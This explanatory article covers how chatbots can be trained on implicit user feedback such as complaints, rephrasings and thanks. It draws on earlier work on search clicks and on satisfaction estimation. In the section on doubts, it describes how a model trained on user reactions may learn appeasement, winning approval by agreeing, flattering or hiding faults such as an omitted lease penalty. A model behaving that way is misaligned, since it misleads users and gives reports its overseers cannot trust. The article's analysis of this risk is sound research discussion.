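# Learning from complaints, rephrasings and other implicit feedback in chatbot conversations

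## What is implicit verbal feedback, and why train on it?

Chatbot users often reveal in their next message how well the last answer served them. They complain, point out a mistake, rephrase the request or say thank you, all without being asked for a rating. Researchers call these reactions implicit feedback, and implicit verbal feedback is the kind expressed in words rather than through clicks or time spent on a page. Search engines were learning from clicks and reworded queries long before today's chatbots existed. A company that runs a chatbot can store its conversations with users in a deployment log, where each reaction directly follows the answer that prompted it. Developers would like to train better models on these logs, but researchers who have tried it disagree about whether the reactions are good enough to train on.

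In an invented example, a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks for a one-paragraph summary. The chatbot returns a bulleted list. The tenant writes "I said one paragraph", and the chatbot returns a shorter list. The tenant then rewords the request: "Write the main terms of this lease as a single paragraph of prose, no bullets." This time the chatbot writes a paragraph. The tenant replies "Thanks, that's what I needed", copies the text into an email and closes the tab.

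Explicit feedback is a reaction that the user gives through a channel made for it, such as a thumbs-down icon or a rating form. If the tenant had clicked thumbs-down under the first list, the log would show clear disapproval but no reason for it. "I said one paragraph" also includes the reason, but somebody has to recognize it as negative feedback.

The tenant's behaviour is also informative, including the copied text, the closed tab and perhaps the shortness of the complaint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training methods described below, lists page view time, closing a tab and repeating a question among the implicit measures that developers use as proxies for preference. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chatbot in a live product, adds emoji reactions and requests to regenerate an answer. The chatbot's developers trained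 small classifiers to predict whether an answer would trigger each signal, but they still describe how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question.

What users say and what they do can both mislead. A user may thank a chatbot out of politeness and then give up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users on the job, argues that actions avoid this problem, since a polite shopper who gives up has still bought nothing. But actions can also hide what a user thought. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copy event as depending on both whether the user liked the answer and whether they acted on it. A user who reads an answer on screen, likes it and leaves produces no copy event, which looks the same in the log as dislike.

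### Five kinds of reaction

The most widely reused classification of verbal reactions comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. They count as feedback any part of a user's message that refers to some part of the model's last response, and sort it into four negative kinds and one positive kind.

| Kind | What the user does | In the lease conversation |
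| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrasing | Puts the same request again, in the same or other words | "Write the main terms of this lease as a single paragraph of prose, no bullets" |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | Tells the chatbot that it went wrong and what to fix | "I said one paragraph" |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | Tells the chatbot that it went wrong and adds nothing | None; "That's wrong" would be one |
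| Asking for clarification | Asks for detail that the answer should have contained | None; "Does the rent include heating?" could be one |
| Praise | Confirms that the answer was good, or gives thanks | "Thanks, that's what I needed" |

The tenant's opening request gets no label, because no answer precedes it. A language model can still mistake such requests for feedback. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed the categories from their instructions and asked a language model only to find text that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 passages. None matched the 101 cases that a human annotator had marked, and many were original requests.

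It isn't always clear which kind of feedback a message contains, or whether it contains any. "I said one paragraph" repeats part of the request, so one could call it a rephrasing. It belongs with the corrections because it refers back to the faulty answer and names the fix, whereas a true rephrasing makes the request again without mentioning the answer. If the tenant asks about heating, the summary may have left something out, or the tenant may have moved on to a new topic. Two human annotators who labeled the same conversations for Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on whether a message contained feedback (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Where both saw feedback, they chose the same kind 79% of the time.

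Papers differ on whether remarks like "that's wrong" are explicit or implicit feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call them explicit cues because the user refers openly to the answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, adopt the same five kinds but call them implicit feedback because nobody asked for them. "Explicit" can then refer to feedback given through buttons and forms.

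### How a reaction can train a model

Pretraining trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of writing. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A pretrained model names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar, while a model with further training names him, gives his dates in office and stops.

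Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of further training, continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller set of requests paired with good answers. A developer who trusts the tenant's thanks could add the final paragraph to that set. The developer can't use the bulleted lists, because this method trains only on examples to imitate.

Complaints become useful when training compares answers. A preference pair is two answers to the same request, one marked as better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a rephrasing almost supplies such a pair, if we assume that the answer after it is better than the answer before it. That assumption holds in the lease example, but the paragraph answered a clearer request than the list did, so part of its advantage comes from the tenant's better wording. As Lambert stresses, "better" only means better than the alternative, so both summaries could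 be wrong about the notice period.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference pairs in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model to answer questions. They then train a reward model, a second network that reads a request and an answer and returns a score $r$, from human comparisons. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

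Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty when the chatbot moves far from the fine-tuned version, because a model trained on the score alone may get worse at things the score misses, such as writing grammatical text.

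*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO, that trains on the pairs without reinforcement learning and without a separate reward model. For each answer in a pair, DPO measures how much more probable the model in training makes it than a frozen reference copy does. With $y_w$ for the better answer, $y_l$ for the worse one, $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen copy, the quantity to minimise is

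$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the (scaled) change in log-probability as the score. $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. Only the gap between the two answers' scores matters. Lambert notes that, as a result, the probability of the better answer often falls in practice too, just by less than that of the worse one, and it is unclear what the model then does with answers outside the data.

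Most reactions in a chat log apply to a single answer, so a user who writes "That's wrong" gives no second answer to compare it with. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO takes the same change in log-probability that DPO uses, compares it with a reference point that represents the model's other possible answers, and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve. Good and bad answers each have their own weight. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, and it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. That tolerance for imbalance matters with chat logs, where complaints far outnumber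 thanks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues observe that a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanks bring less practical benefit. They chose KTO for their own data because the complaints and praise came from different requests.

All of these methods discard most of what the tenant wrote. "I said one paragraph" becomes a single mark against the list, and the request for a paragraph is lost. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training with language feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) order methods by how much they compress a critique, from keeping it whole during training to reducing it to one number. Keeping the full text preserves the instruction, but they warn that a model may then learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including mistaken ones.

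The last tool is the LLM judge, a language model that grades an answer or picks the better of two. Researchers use judges both to label training data and to measure whether training worked. To measure training, they typically show the judge a request with two answers, one from the model before training and one from the model after it, and the judge picks a winner or declares a tie. Judges are cheap and fast, but they are biased. Lambert mentions that GPT-4 is known to favor long answers and text that resembles its own. This bias is a serious problem when researchers want to measure whether a model did what a particular user wanted, since the judge may prefer a neatly formatted bulleted list to the answer that user asked for.

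### The case for the signal, and the doubts

Paid preference data is expensive. Lambert describes a smaller contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over some six weeks and a good share of the early batches unfit for use. Implicit feedback is a by-product of people using the system. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, call multi-turn conversations among the most abundant data that language models produce and complain that developers typically discard them. In one of their examples, which is similar to the lease, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a sentence, and answers "I said YES or NO only". Nobody was paid to provide that label, though finding it among ordinary messages takes work.

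The labels also come from organic users, people who use the system for their own purposes and know what they wanted. An annotator comparing two summaries of a lease isn't the person renting the flat. Lambert says it is still an open question whether preferences collected from professional annotators carry over to ordinary users. He also reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A company's own log meets that condition automatically, but public logs often do not. For example, the conversations in WildChat, a public collection on which Kleine Buening and colleagues trained much smaller models, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

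One drawback of implicit feedback is that it is sparse and noisy. Many users who notice a mistake carry on without reacting, so the log records nothing. Training on the reactions that do appear assumes that, on average, users are more satisfied with the answer after their intervention than with the one before it. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a model to individual users, makes this assumption explicit. There are many exceptions. The chatbot may misunderstand, the user's goal may change, or the message may advance the task without criticising anything. Some complaints also apply to only one person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should have been vegan. In that paper, a model classified real complaints by whether the lesson should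 apply to everyone who asks the same thing, and slightly under half met that test.

Training results are also mixed. Liu and colleagues found that using the content of complaints helped on short, human-written test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend attribute this largely to the LLM judges, which they say often failed to recognise the answer that had fixed the user's problem. The dispute is unsettled, and it matters because most of the positive results also rely on automatic graders.

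Selection bias is a separate concern that more data does not fix. It arises when the users or answers that yield feedback differ from those that do not. If impatient people complain and contented people leave, a model trained on the complaints learns about impatient people. Praise is biased too. Liu and colleagues found users praising the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused.

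Even with a complete and accurate log, a model that trains on reactions may learn appeasement, which means winning good reactions by agreeing, flattering or hiding faults. This could start with thanks like the tenant's. The tenant can see that the summary is one paragraph but, having probably not studied the lease, can't see whether it leaves out a penalty for moving out early, so the thanks could reward an omission as much as brevity. For this reason, *Learning through Discernment* advises trusting a user's verdict only where the user can check the result. Lambert passes on a related question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a request should also judge the answers, given the risk of flattery. A paid project can give the two jobs to different people, but with implicit feedback the same person always does both.

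## What did web search learn from clicks and reworded queries?

A search engine answers a query with a ranked list of links and can log which ones the user clicks. Users don't click links to rate them, but researchers began training ranking systems on clicks because users rarely agreed to rate results and expert judgments of which pages suited which queries were expensive. They ran into several problems that now recur with chat logs, and worked out a mathematical correction for one of them, how a result's position on the page affects clicks.

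### A click as a comparison

Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, argued that a click should not be read as a vote for the page. The evidence came from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. LASER had run three ranking methods that human assessors found substantially different in quality, yet the average rank of the links that users clicked was almost the same for all three, a little above 6. Joachims attributed this to users scanning only the first ten or so links and clicking whatever looks most promising there, however good or bad the list is.

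A click suggests how a result compares with the ones the user skipped. Suppose a user gets ten results and clicks only result 3. If they read down from the top, they saw results 1 and 2 and passed them over, so result 3 probably looked more relevant to them than either. That gives two preferences, 3 over 1 and 3 over 2. The click doesn't show how result 3 compares with results 4 to 10, which the user may never have looked at, and result 3 could still be a poor page. In Joachims's example, someone searches for "support vector machine" and clicks links 1, 3 and 7. The rule places link 3 above link 2, and link 7 above links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on link 1 yields no preference because there are no links above it.

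These comparisons have the same form as the preference pairs that now train chatbots. Joachims's learning method, the Ranking SVM, scores each page for a query using a weighted sum of features, such as the page's rank in other search engines and the overlap between its title and the query. Training adjusts the weights so that the clicked page outscores the skipped one by a set margin in as many pairs as possible. A reward model learns to score answers from pairs in much the same way.

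To test the method, Joachims built a search engine that merged results from five others, and about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it for their ordinary searches. After collecting 260 queries with at least one click, he trained a ranking and compared it with Google's. He merged the two rankings into one list, so that users reading from the top saw nearly equal numbers of links from each, and checked which ranking's links got more clicks. The learned ranking got more on 29 queries and Google's on 13. On the other 46, the counts were equal or nobody clicked. The users were few and often searched for scientific material, so the result mainly shows that clicks can be used to fit a ranking to a small group with shared interests.

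### Position and trust

The rule assumes that users have looked at the results above the one they click. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, checked this with an eye tracker. They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions, starting each from Google, and obtained usable eye data for 29. The students mostly read from the top down. Before clicking result 3, they had looked at result 2 in 82.6% of cases and at result 1 in 73.9%.

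The students also looked at results 1 and 2 about equally often but clicked result 1 far more. Google may have put the better page first, or the students may have trusted its order. To find out, Joachims and colleagues ran a second experiment, with usable data from 16 participants. Some saw Google's normal list, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole list reversed. None suspected any manipulation. Separate judges, who saw the results in random order, ranked them by how relevant they looked.

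Students tended to click the upper of the top two results even when the judges preferred the lower one, which Joachims and colleagues call trust bias. On the normal list, when students clicked just one of the top two, they chose result 1 in 19 of the 20 searches where the judges preferred it and in 5 of the 7 where the judges preferred result 2. With the top two swapped, the upper result still got more clicks than the lower one, 10 to 7, in cases where the judges preferred the lower one. The counts are small, but the tendency appeared in both versions of the list.

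When the list was reversed, the students scanned further down, clicked less often (0.64 times per query instead of 0.80) and chose pages that the judges ranked lower. Clicks therefore also depend on what else is on the page. A mediocre result can collect clicks because its neighbours are worse, and someone who sees only the clicks can't tell it from a good result among good neighbours.

Clicks worked much better as comparisons between results than as votes for a result. In the first experiment, preferences from the skipping rule matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule was about as accurate on the swapped and reversed lists. These figures are for judgments of the short descriptions under each link, which are all a user sees before clicking. When judges assessed the pages themselves, the rule matched them 78.2% of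 the time, and two judges agreed 86.4% of the time.

Joachims and colleagues had less success with assuming that a user's later click lands on a better result than an earlier one, on the reasoning that the user had kept looking. In the second experiment, this assumption matched the judges' view of the descriptions only 46.9% of the time, no better than chance. It matched their view of the pages 64.3% of the time, but with a wide margin of error.

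Even the skipping rule is biased. A skipped link always sits above the clicked one, so every preference contradicts the search engine's order. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that a system trained only on such preferences tends to reverse the existing ranking. Joachims had worked around this in 2002 by adding 50 artificial preferences for every clicked page, each placing it above another candidate chosen at random. This kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original.

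### Time on the page, and searches without a click

A user may click a link, see at once that the page is useless and go back. To filter out such clicks, researchers measure dwell time, the time a user spends on a page after clicking a link to it. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Awadallah and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual convention of counting only clicks followed by a stay of 30 seconds or more. The reasoning is that people stay longer on pages that satisfy them.

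A fixed time threshold works badly for some pages. Someone who needs a phone number may find it in five seconds, while someone lost in a confusing manual may stay for ten minutes. Kim and colleagues instead estimated, for different groups of clicks, how long satisfied and dissatisfied users stay on a page, and trained a model on those estimates. It predicted satisfaction significantly better than the simpler methods they compared it with.

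The wider evidence on reading time is mixed. Joachims and colleagues cite one study in which reading time indicated interest in news stories and another in which it helped predict relevance during ordinary browsing. They also cite a 2004 study of search tasks by Kelly and Belkin, who found that reading time varied too much between people and between tasks to indicate relevance.

Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, studied how well behaviour can stand in for stated satisfaction, partly because asking for ratings takes time and can change how people search. According to Joachims and colleagues, an earlier version of this work, presented in 2003, showed that the total time spent with the search engine and the number of clicks both helped to indicate satisfaction. Unlike dwell time, these measures cover more than a single page.

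Some successful searches produce no clicks. A user who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the forecast on the results page and leave. Researchers call this good abandonment, and it looks the same in a click log as bad abandonment, where the user gives up. The problem is worse on phones, where search companies try to answer directly on the results page. Researchers have tried to separate the two kinds there by using reading times and touch gestures, which a phone can record without a click.

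### Reworded queries

The next query can help show whether a search succeeded when clicks are misleading. Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013) note in *Beyond Clicks* that users can click and still be dissatisfied, or be satisfied without clicking, so they studied how similar the next query is to the current one and how soon it follows. In one of their examples, a user who searched for "greenfield, mn accident" tried again with a query beginning "woman dies in". Two similar queries in quick succession suggest that the first one failed, whereas an unrelated query an hour later probably starts a new task.

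A reworded query can mean that a ranking that was once good has gone out of date. Kiseleva, Crestan and colleagues (2014) give the example of the query "CIKM conference", which refers to an annual computer science meeting. In 2013 users were satisfied with the site for that year's conference, and most clicked it. In 2014 the same link was out of date, and users who saw it had reason to search again. A system that pooled clicks from both years would have kept recommending the old site.

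When a search fails, a later successful one can reveal what the user wanted. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) uses that term for a series of queries that serve the same need. One visitor to Cornell's library site searched for "NDLF", looking for the National Digital Library Foundation, and the engine returned only meeting notes that mentioned people who worked there. Clicks on those results could not have helped, because the right page wasn't among them. Users in this position often reword their query, and a later query may bring up the right page. Radlinski and Joachims infer that the user would have preferred that page to the earlier results, and they record the preference under the earlier query.

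They checked this idea against human judges, using searches by 16 people. When the earlier query got no clicks, they assumed a page clicked later in the chain was better than the earlier query's top two results. This matched the judges 84.5% of the time, close to the 86.4% agreement between judges. When the earlier query did get a click, a similar comparison matched the judges only about 68% of the time. Ignoring a list of results, rewording the query and then clicking a result is therefore much stronger evidence than rewording alone.

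This method can also teach a search engine vocabulary. If people often search for "special collections" and then for "rare books", pages that suit the second query may suit the first, even if they never contain its words. Similarly, if people type "Lexis Nexus" before finding the database Lexis Nexis, the engine can learn to connect the misspelling to the database. On the Cornell library's search engine, a ranking trained with query chains beat both the original ranking and one trained on clicks without the chains.

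### Correcting for what users never saw

None of these methods fully removes position bias. Pages low in a list get few clicks because few people look that far, and a system that learns from raw clicks will keep them low. The correction in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* assumes that a user clicks a result only if they examine it and find it relevant. It also assumes that the chance they examine it, called its propensity, depends only on its rank.

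In an invented example, page A sits at rank 1, where every user examines it, and is relevant to 30 of every 100 people who search. Page B sits at rank 8, where only 20% of users examine it, and is relevant to 60 of every 100. On average, A gets 30 clicks and B gets 12, because only a fifth of the 60 people who would want B look at it. Raw clicks therefore put A first. Dividing each click by the propensity of its rank, meaning the share of users who examine that rank, makes a click on A count as 1 and a click on B count as 1/0.2, or 5. The totals become 30 and 60, matching the number of people each page would serve, and B moves to the top.

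This is inverse propensity weighting. To use it for training, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel need a measure of how good a new ranking is. They add up the ranks at which it places the relevant results, so a lower total is better. The log reveals only the relevant results that users examined, so they estimate the total from the clicks:

$$\hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{y \text{ clicked in search } i} \frac{\text{rank}_S(y)}{p_i(y)}$$

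Here $n$ is the number of searches, $\text{rank}_S(y)$ is the position of result $y$ in the new ranking $S$, and $p_i(y)$ is the propensity of the rank at which the user originally saw it. A relevant result enters the sum only when the user examines it, which happens with probability $p$, and it then contributes its rank divided by $p$. Its average contribution is $p \times \text{rank}/p$, which equals its rank. The estimate is therefore correct on average, even though most relevant results never receive a click. It also doesn't treat a missing click as a sign of dislike.

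The engine still has to estimate the propensities. If rank 8 gets few clicks, few people may look there, or the engine may put worse pages there. To separate the two, the engine can move the same result between ranks for a random share of searches. If users click a page 40% of the time at rank 1 and 8% of the time at rank 8, the difference comes from the rank, so rank 8 gets a fifth of the attention that rank 1 gets. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel did this for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one at a random rank among the first 21. The smallest propensity they estimated was about 0.12, so a click at that rank counted as roughly eight clicks.

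Large weights also magnify accidents, since a mistaken click at rank 8 counts five times. In simulations with few clicks, the weighted method did worse than one that ignored the bias, though capping the weights helped. With more clicks, the weighted method approached the quality of a system trained on complete human ratings, while the unweighted method barely improved, because extra data reduces random error but not bias.

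The weighted method also kept its advantage when almost 60% of the simulated clicks landed on irrelevant pages. Once the weights have removed the effect of position, mistaken clicks add the same amount, on average, to every irrelevant page. Relevant pages therefore still rank higher as long as users who see them click more often than users who see irrelevant pages. Errors in the propensities were riskier, because although setting a small propensity too high did little harm, setting it too low could damage the ranking.

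The weighted ranking was trained on 21 days of clicks and then tested live on the same engine. Against the hand-tuned ranking that was in use when the clicks were collected, it won on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranking trained on the same clicks without weights, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102. The simple model assumes that rank affects only whether people look at a result, so it leaves out the trust bias that the eye-tracking study found. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel say that the model can be extended to cover this bias.

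### From result lists to conversations

A chatbot usually shows one answer, so a dissatisfied user can't skip it and choose another. That answer has to be compared with a different one, often the one that follows the complaint or rewording. Query chains, the closest precedent in search, suggest looking for a later success as well as an earlier failure. But the rule about later clicks failed, which is a reason not to assume that the second answer is better. In chat, the later answer also has the advantage of a clearer request, as in the lease example.

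Chat gives better evidence than search in one respect, because a chatbot's user can read the whole answer before reacting and may explain what is wrong with it, while a searcher clicks after reading only a line or two about a page. But good abandonment is a bigger problem in chat, because the whole answer is already on the screen and a satisfied user can leave without responding.

Inverse propensity weighting is harder to transfer to chat. It works in search because the engine controls a result's rank and can move the same page up or down to see how its clicks change. In chat, the chance that a user reacts depends on the answer itself. Users may not comment on a confident, polished mistake but complain about a clumsy one, and rewriting the answer to test this changes what is being evaluated. The method also requires that the chance of a reaction depend only on what the system can observe,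 and a chat log doesn't record whether the user noticed the mistake.

Weighting also cannot recover reactions that had no chance of happening. The proof that the search estimate is correct requires every relevant result to have some chance of being seen. If no user can spot a particular kind of error in a chatbot's answers, the log will contain no complaints about it to weight.

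## How can satisfaction be read from the text of a conversation?

A satisfaction estimate is a score, computed from a conversation, of how satisfied the user was with an answer or with the whole exchange. Search companies based their estimates mainly on clicks and time spent on a page, but chat logs also contain what the user wrote. Researchers began estimating satisfaction from conversations in the 1990s, when the systems they studied were telephone services that gave train times. The methods differ in what they take as input and in whose judgments they learn to predict. They also measure different things under the name "satisfaction", so it helps to distinguish these before comparing scores.

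### Mood, judgment and correctness

A follow-up message can give evidence about the user's mood, their judgment of the answer, and whether the answer was right. In the invented exchanges below, the tenant from the lease example asks how much notice they must give before moving out. The lease requires three months.

| Chatbot's answer | Tenant's next message | Mood | Judgment of the answer | Was it right? |
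| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Your lease sets out the notice period." | "Brilliant, I'd never have thought of looking there." | Annoyed | Bad | True but useless |
| "I can't find a notice period." | "No worries, thanks for trying." | Calm | Bad | No |
| "Three months." | "Three months! This landlord is a crook." | Angry | Good | Yes |
| "One month." | "Perfect, thank you!" | Pleased | Good | No |
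| "Three months." | "That's wrong, it's always one month." | Annoyed | Bad | Yes |

Sentiment analysis labels the mood of a text as positive or negative. It would probably mark "Brilliant" and "thanks for trying" as positive and the outburst about the landlord as negative, and all three labels would be wrong as judgments of the answer. Even a system that identified every user's judgment correctly would approve "One month", because the tenant believes it until the landlord demands two more months' rent, after the conversation has ended.

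### PARADISE: task success and effort

In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) wanted to predict how users would rate a spoken system without surveying them every time. They started by comparing two train timetable systems. One confirmed each detail with a yes-or-no question. It made fewer mistakes, but its dialogues were about twice as long. The other included its guess in the next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?") and left the caller to object if it was wrong. It was unclear whether accuracy or speed mattered more to users.

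The method takes two kinds of input. For task success, it compares the details exchanged in the dialogue, such as the departure city and the time of the train, with the correct ones, and expresses the match as Cohen's kappa. For dialogue costs, it counts things a good system would keep low, such as the total number of utterances or the number spent repairing a misunderstanding. Users also fill in a satisfaction survey, and linear regression finds the weights that best reproduce their ratings:

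$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ is task success, $c_i$ are the costs, and $\alpha$ and $w_i$ are the weights. The function $\mathcal{N}$ puts every measure on the same scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so the size of a weight shows how much that factor matters.

Walker and colleagues worked through an example with invented data for 16 users. Task success got a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances 0.78, and together they accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. Total length dropped out of the formula, partly because it was correlated with the number of repairs. The system that confirmed everything had higher average task success (0.83 against 0.66) but lower average satisfaction (2 against 3.5). The formula ranked it lower, though the difference in performance narrowly missed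 statistical significance. The example shows how an estimate fitted to users' ratings can favor the system that gets more details wrong.

Once the weights are known, satisfaction with new dialogues can be estimated without a survey. Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights to other systems or tasks without further experiments. For a modern chatbot, the larger obstacle is that someone has to know the correct details in advance, and a request to summarize a lease has no predefined correct answer. *PARADISE* remains a common baseline, but the 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* says that sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it to assess effectively and that researchers now use it much less. The idea is still used where tasks have definite goals. For example, *Schema-Guided User Satisfaction Modeling for Task-Oriented Dialogues* predicts satisfaction from how many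 of the user's preferences the system met and how important each one was.

### Learning from rated dialogues

Later methods dropped the hand-picked measures and trained classifiers directly on the text of rated conversations. *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the User Satisfaction Simulation dataset, or USS, the largest set of ratings at the time. It contains 6,800 dialogues from Chinese online shopping support, booking assistants and conversations about movies. Forty hired annotators rated the user's satisfaction at every turn from 1 to 5.

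The annotators had to rate each turn using only the conversation up to that point, before the user's next message. A 3 meant the system understood the request and met it partly, or explained how the user could get it met. A 5 meant it met the request completely and efficiently. The labels are therefore an outsider's assessment of the system's performance and do not use the user's reaction. Agreement among annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.574.

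About 83% of the labels that outsiders gave to turns were 3, meaning normal, even though Sun and colleagues had kept only conversations in which an emotion classifier found anger, disgust, fear or sadness. Some of those emotions may have had nothing to do with the system, and some may have been the classifier's mistakes.

The classifiers did poorly. For each of the five ratings, Sun and colleagues measured the share of cases that a model identified correctly, then averaged the five shares, so always answering 3 would score 0.20. The best model scored 0.339 on the shopping dialogues and less on the other collections. For detecting dissatisfied turns, the best F1 score on any of the five source collections was 0.274 (F1 combines the share of dissatisfied turns a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect). When they trained a model on one English collection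 and tested it on another, the averaged score was between 0.198 and 0.254, close to the 0.20 from always answering 3.

The alternative is to ask the users. In the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which teams build chatbots for casual conversation, the device ends each conversation by asking "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and takes a spoken rating from 1 to 5. The rating is optional and only some users give one, according to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) trained on such conversations with thousands of Alexa users, many of whom had left a rating, and outperformed earlier prediction methods. These ratings come from the users themselves, but each one covers a whole conversation and measures willingness to talk to the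 chatbot again, so it doesn't identify which answers were good or bad.

### Predicting a complaint before it comes

In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) judged dissatisfaction from the user's next message instead of a rating. They studied the part of Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's entry in the Alexa Prize, that generated replies with GPT-2, an early language model. They decided against training on user sentiment because people sometimes can't avoid expressing negative emotions, as when a user reports that the cat has been sick on the couch, and sentiment classifiers tend not to separate feelings about the conversation from other feelings.

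See and Manning defined eight kinds of dissatisfied reply, including asking what the bot means, saying that it misheard, criticizing it, objecting on privacy grounds and asking to stop. Hand-written text patterns caught the common phrasings. They compared every other message with 3,240 messages that an expert had labeled, and scored it by the share of the most similar ones that were dissatisfied. About 11.6% of replies expressed dissatisfaction. Requests to stop were the largest group, at 3.7%, though they concede that every user has to stop eventually.

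To test how well users' reactions tracked the bot's mistakes, an annotator examined 100 randomly chosen bot replies without seeing what the user said next and found errors in 53 of them. Users expressed dissatisfaction immediately after only 8 of those 53 replies. Some users explained facts about the world to the bot, such as what cleaning a room involves. Conversely, 28% of complaints that the bot was repeating itself followed replies in which the annotator had found no error. Some of those users may have been referring to something earlier in the conversation, or to something a different Alexa Prize bot had said.

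A complaint can be detected only after the bot has replied badly. See and Manning therefore trained a second model on about 315,000 exchanges to predict, from the conversation so far and the bot's reply, whether the user's next message would be dissatisfied. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the detected complaints (0.30, where 1 is perfect). They did not correlate significantly with the bot's errors (0.02), but correlated modestly with whether the user was already dissatisfied (0.26). The model had largely learned to recognize unhappy users, which is easier than recognizing bad replies.

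The model that predicts dissatisfaction was still useful for choosing between replies. At 270 points in real conversations, See and Manning had the chatbot generate 20 possible replies. An expert then compared the reply with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction to one picked at random, without knowing which was which. The expert preferred the model's choice in 46.3% of cases and the random one in 35.6%, with no preference in the rest. All 20 replies follow the same conversation, so the user's earlier unhappiness can't affect the ranking, and See and Manning suggest that this may be why the model does better here. Likewise, when a chatbot is trained on users' reactions, a score that mixes the user's state with the answer's quality does less harm if it compares two answers given to the same user at the same moment.

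### SPUR: rubrics written by a language model

Earlier classifiers predicted whether users were satisfied but didn't explain why. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), mostly at Microsoft, tried to get both a prediction and an explanation from GPT-4. They tested their method, SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), on 50,000 anonymized conversations that users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot had marked with a like or a dislike. SPUR works in three steps.

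1. **Extraction.** GPT-4 receives a conversation that the user liked and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction. It does the same for dissatisfaction in the disliked conversations.
2. **Summary.** GPT-4 condenses these reasons, in batches of 100, into a rubric of at most ten items for satisfaction and another ten for dissatisfaction. Each new batch includes the previous version of the rubric, so the final version draws on far more conversations than would fit in a single prompt.
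3. **Scoring.** For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each item applies. If it does, GPT-4 rates how strongly it affects the user's satisfaction, from 1 to 10, and otherwise the item gets 0.

The final score is the sum of the satisfaction items minus the sum of the dissatisfaction items:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i - \sum_{j=1}^{10} d_j$$

The score runs from −100 to 100. Suppose GPT-4 added 8 points for the tenant's thanks, subtracted 5 for the repeated request, and found nothing else. The conversation would score 3, which is mildly positive but doesn't show that two answers failed and the third succeeded.

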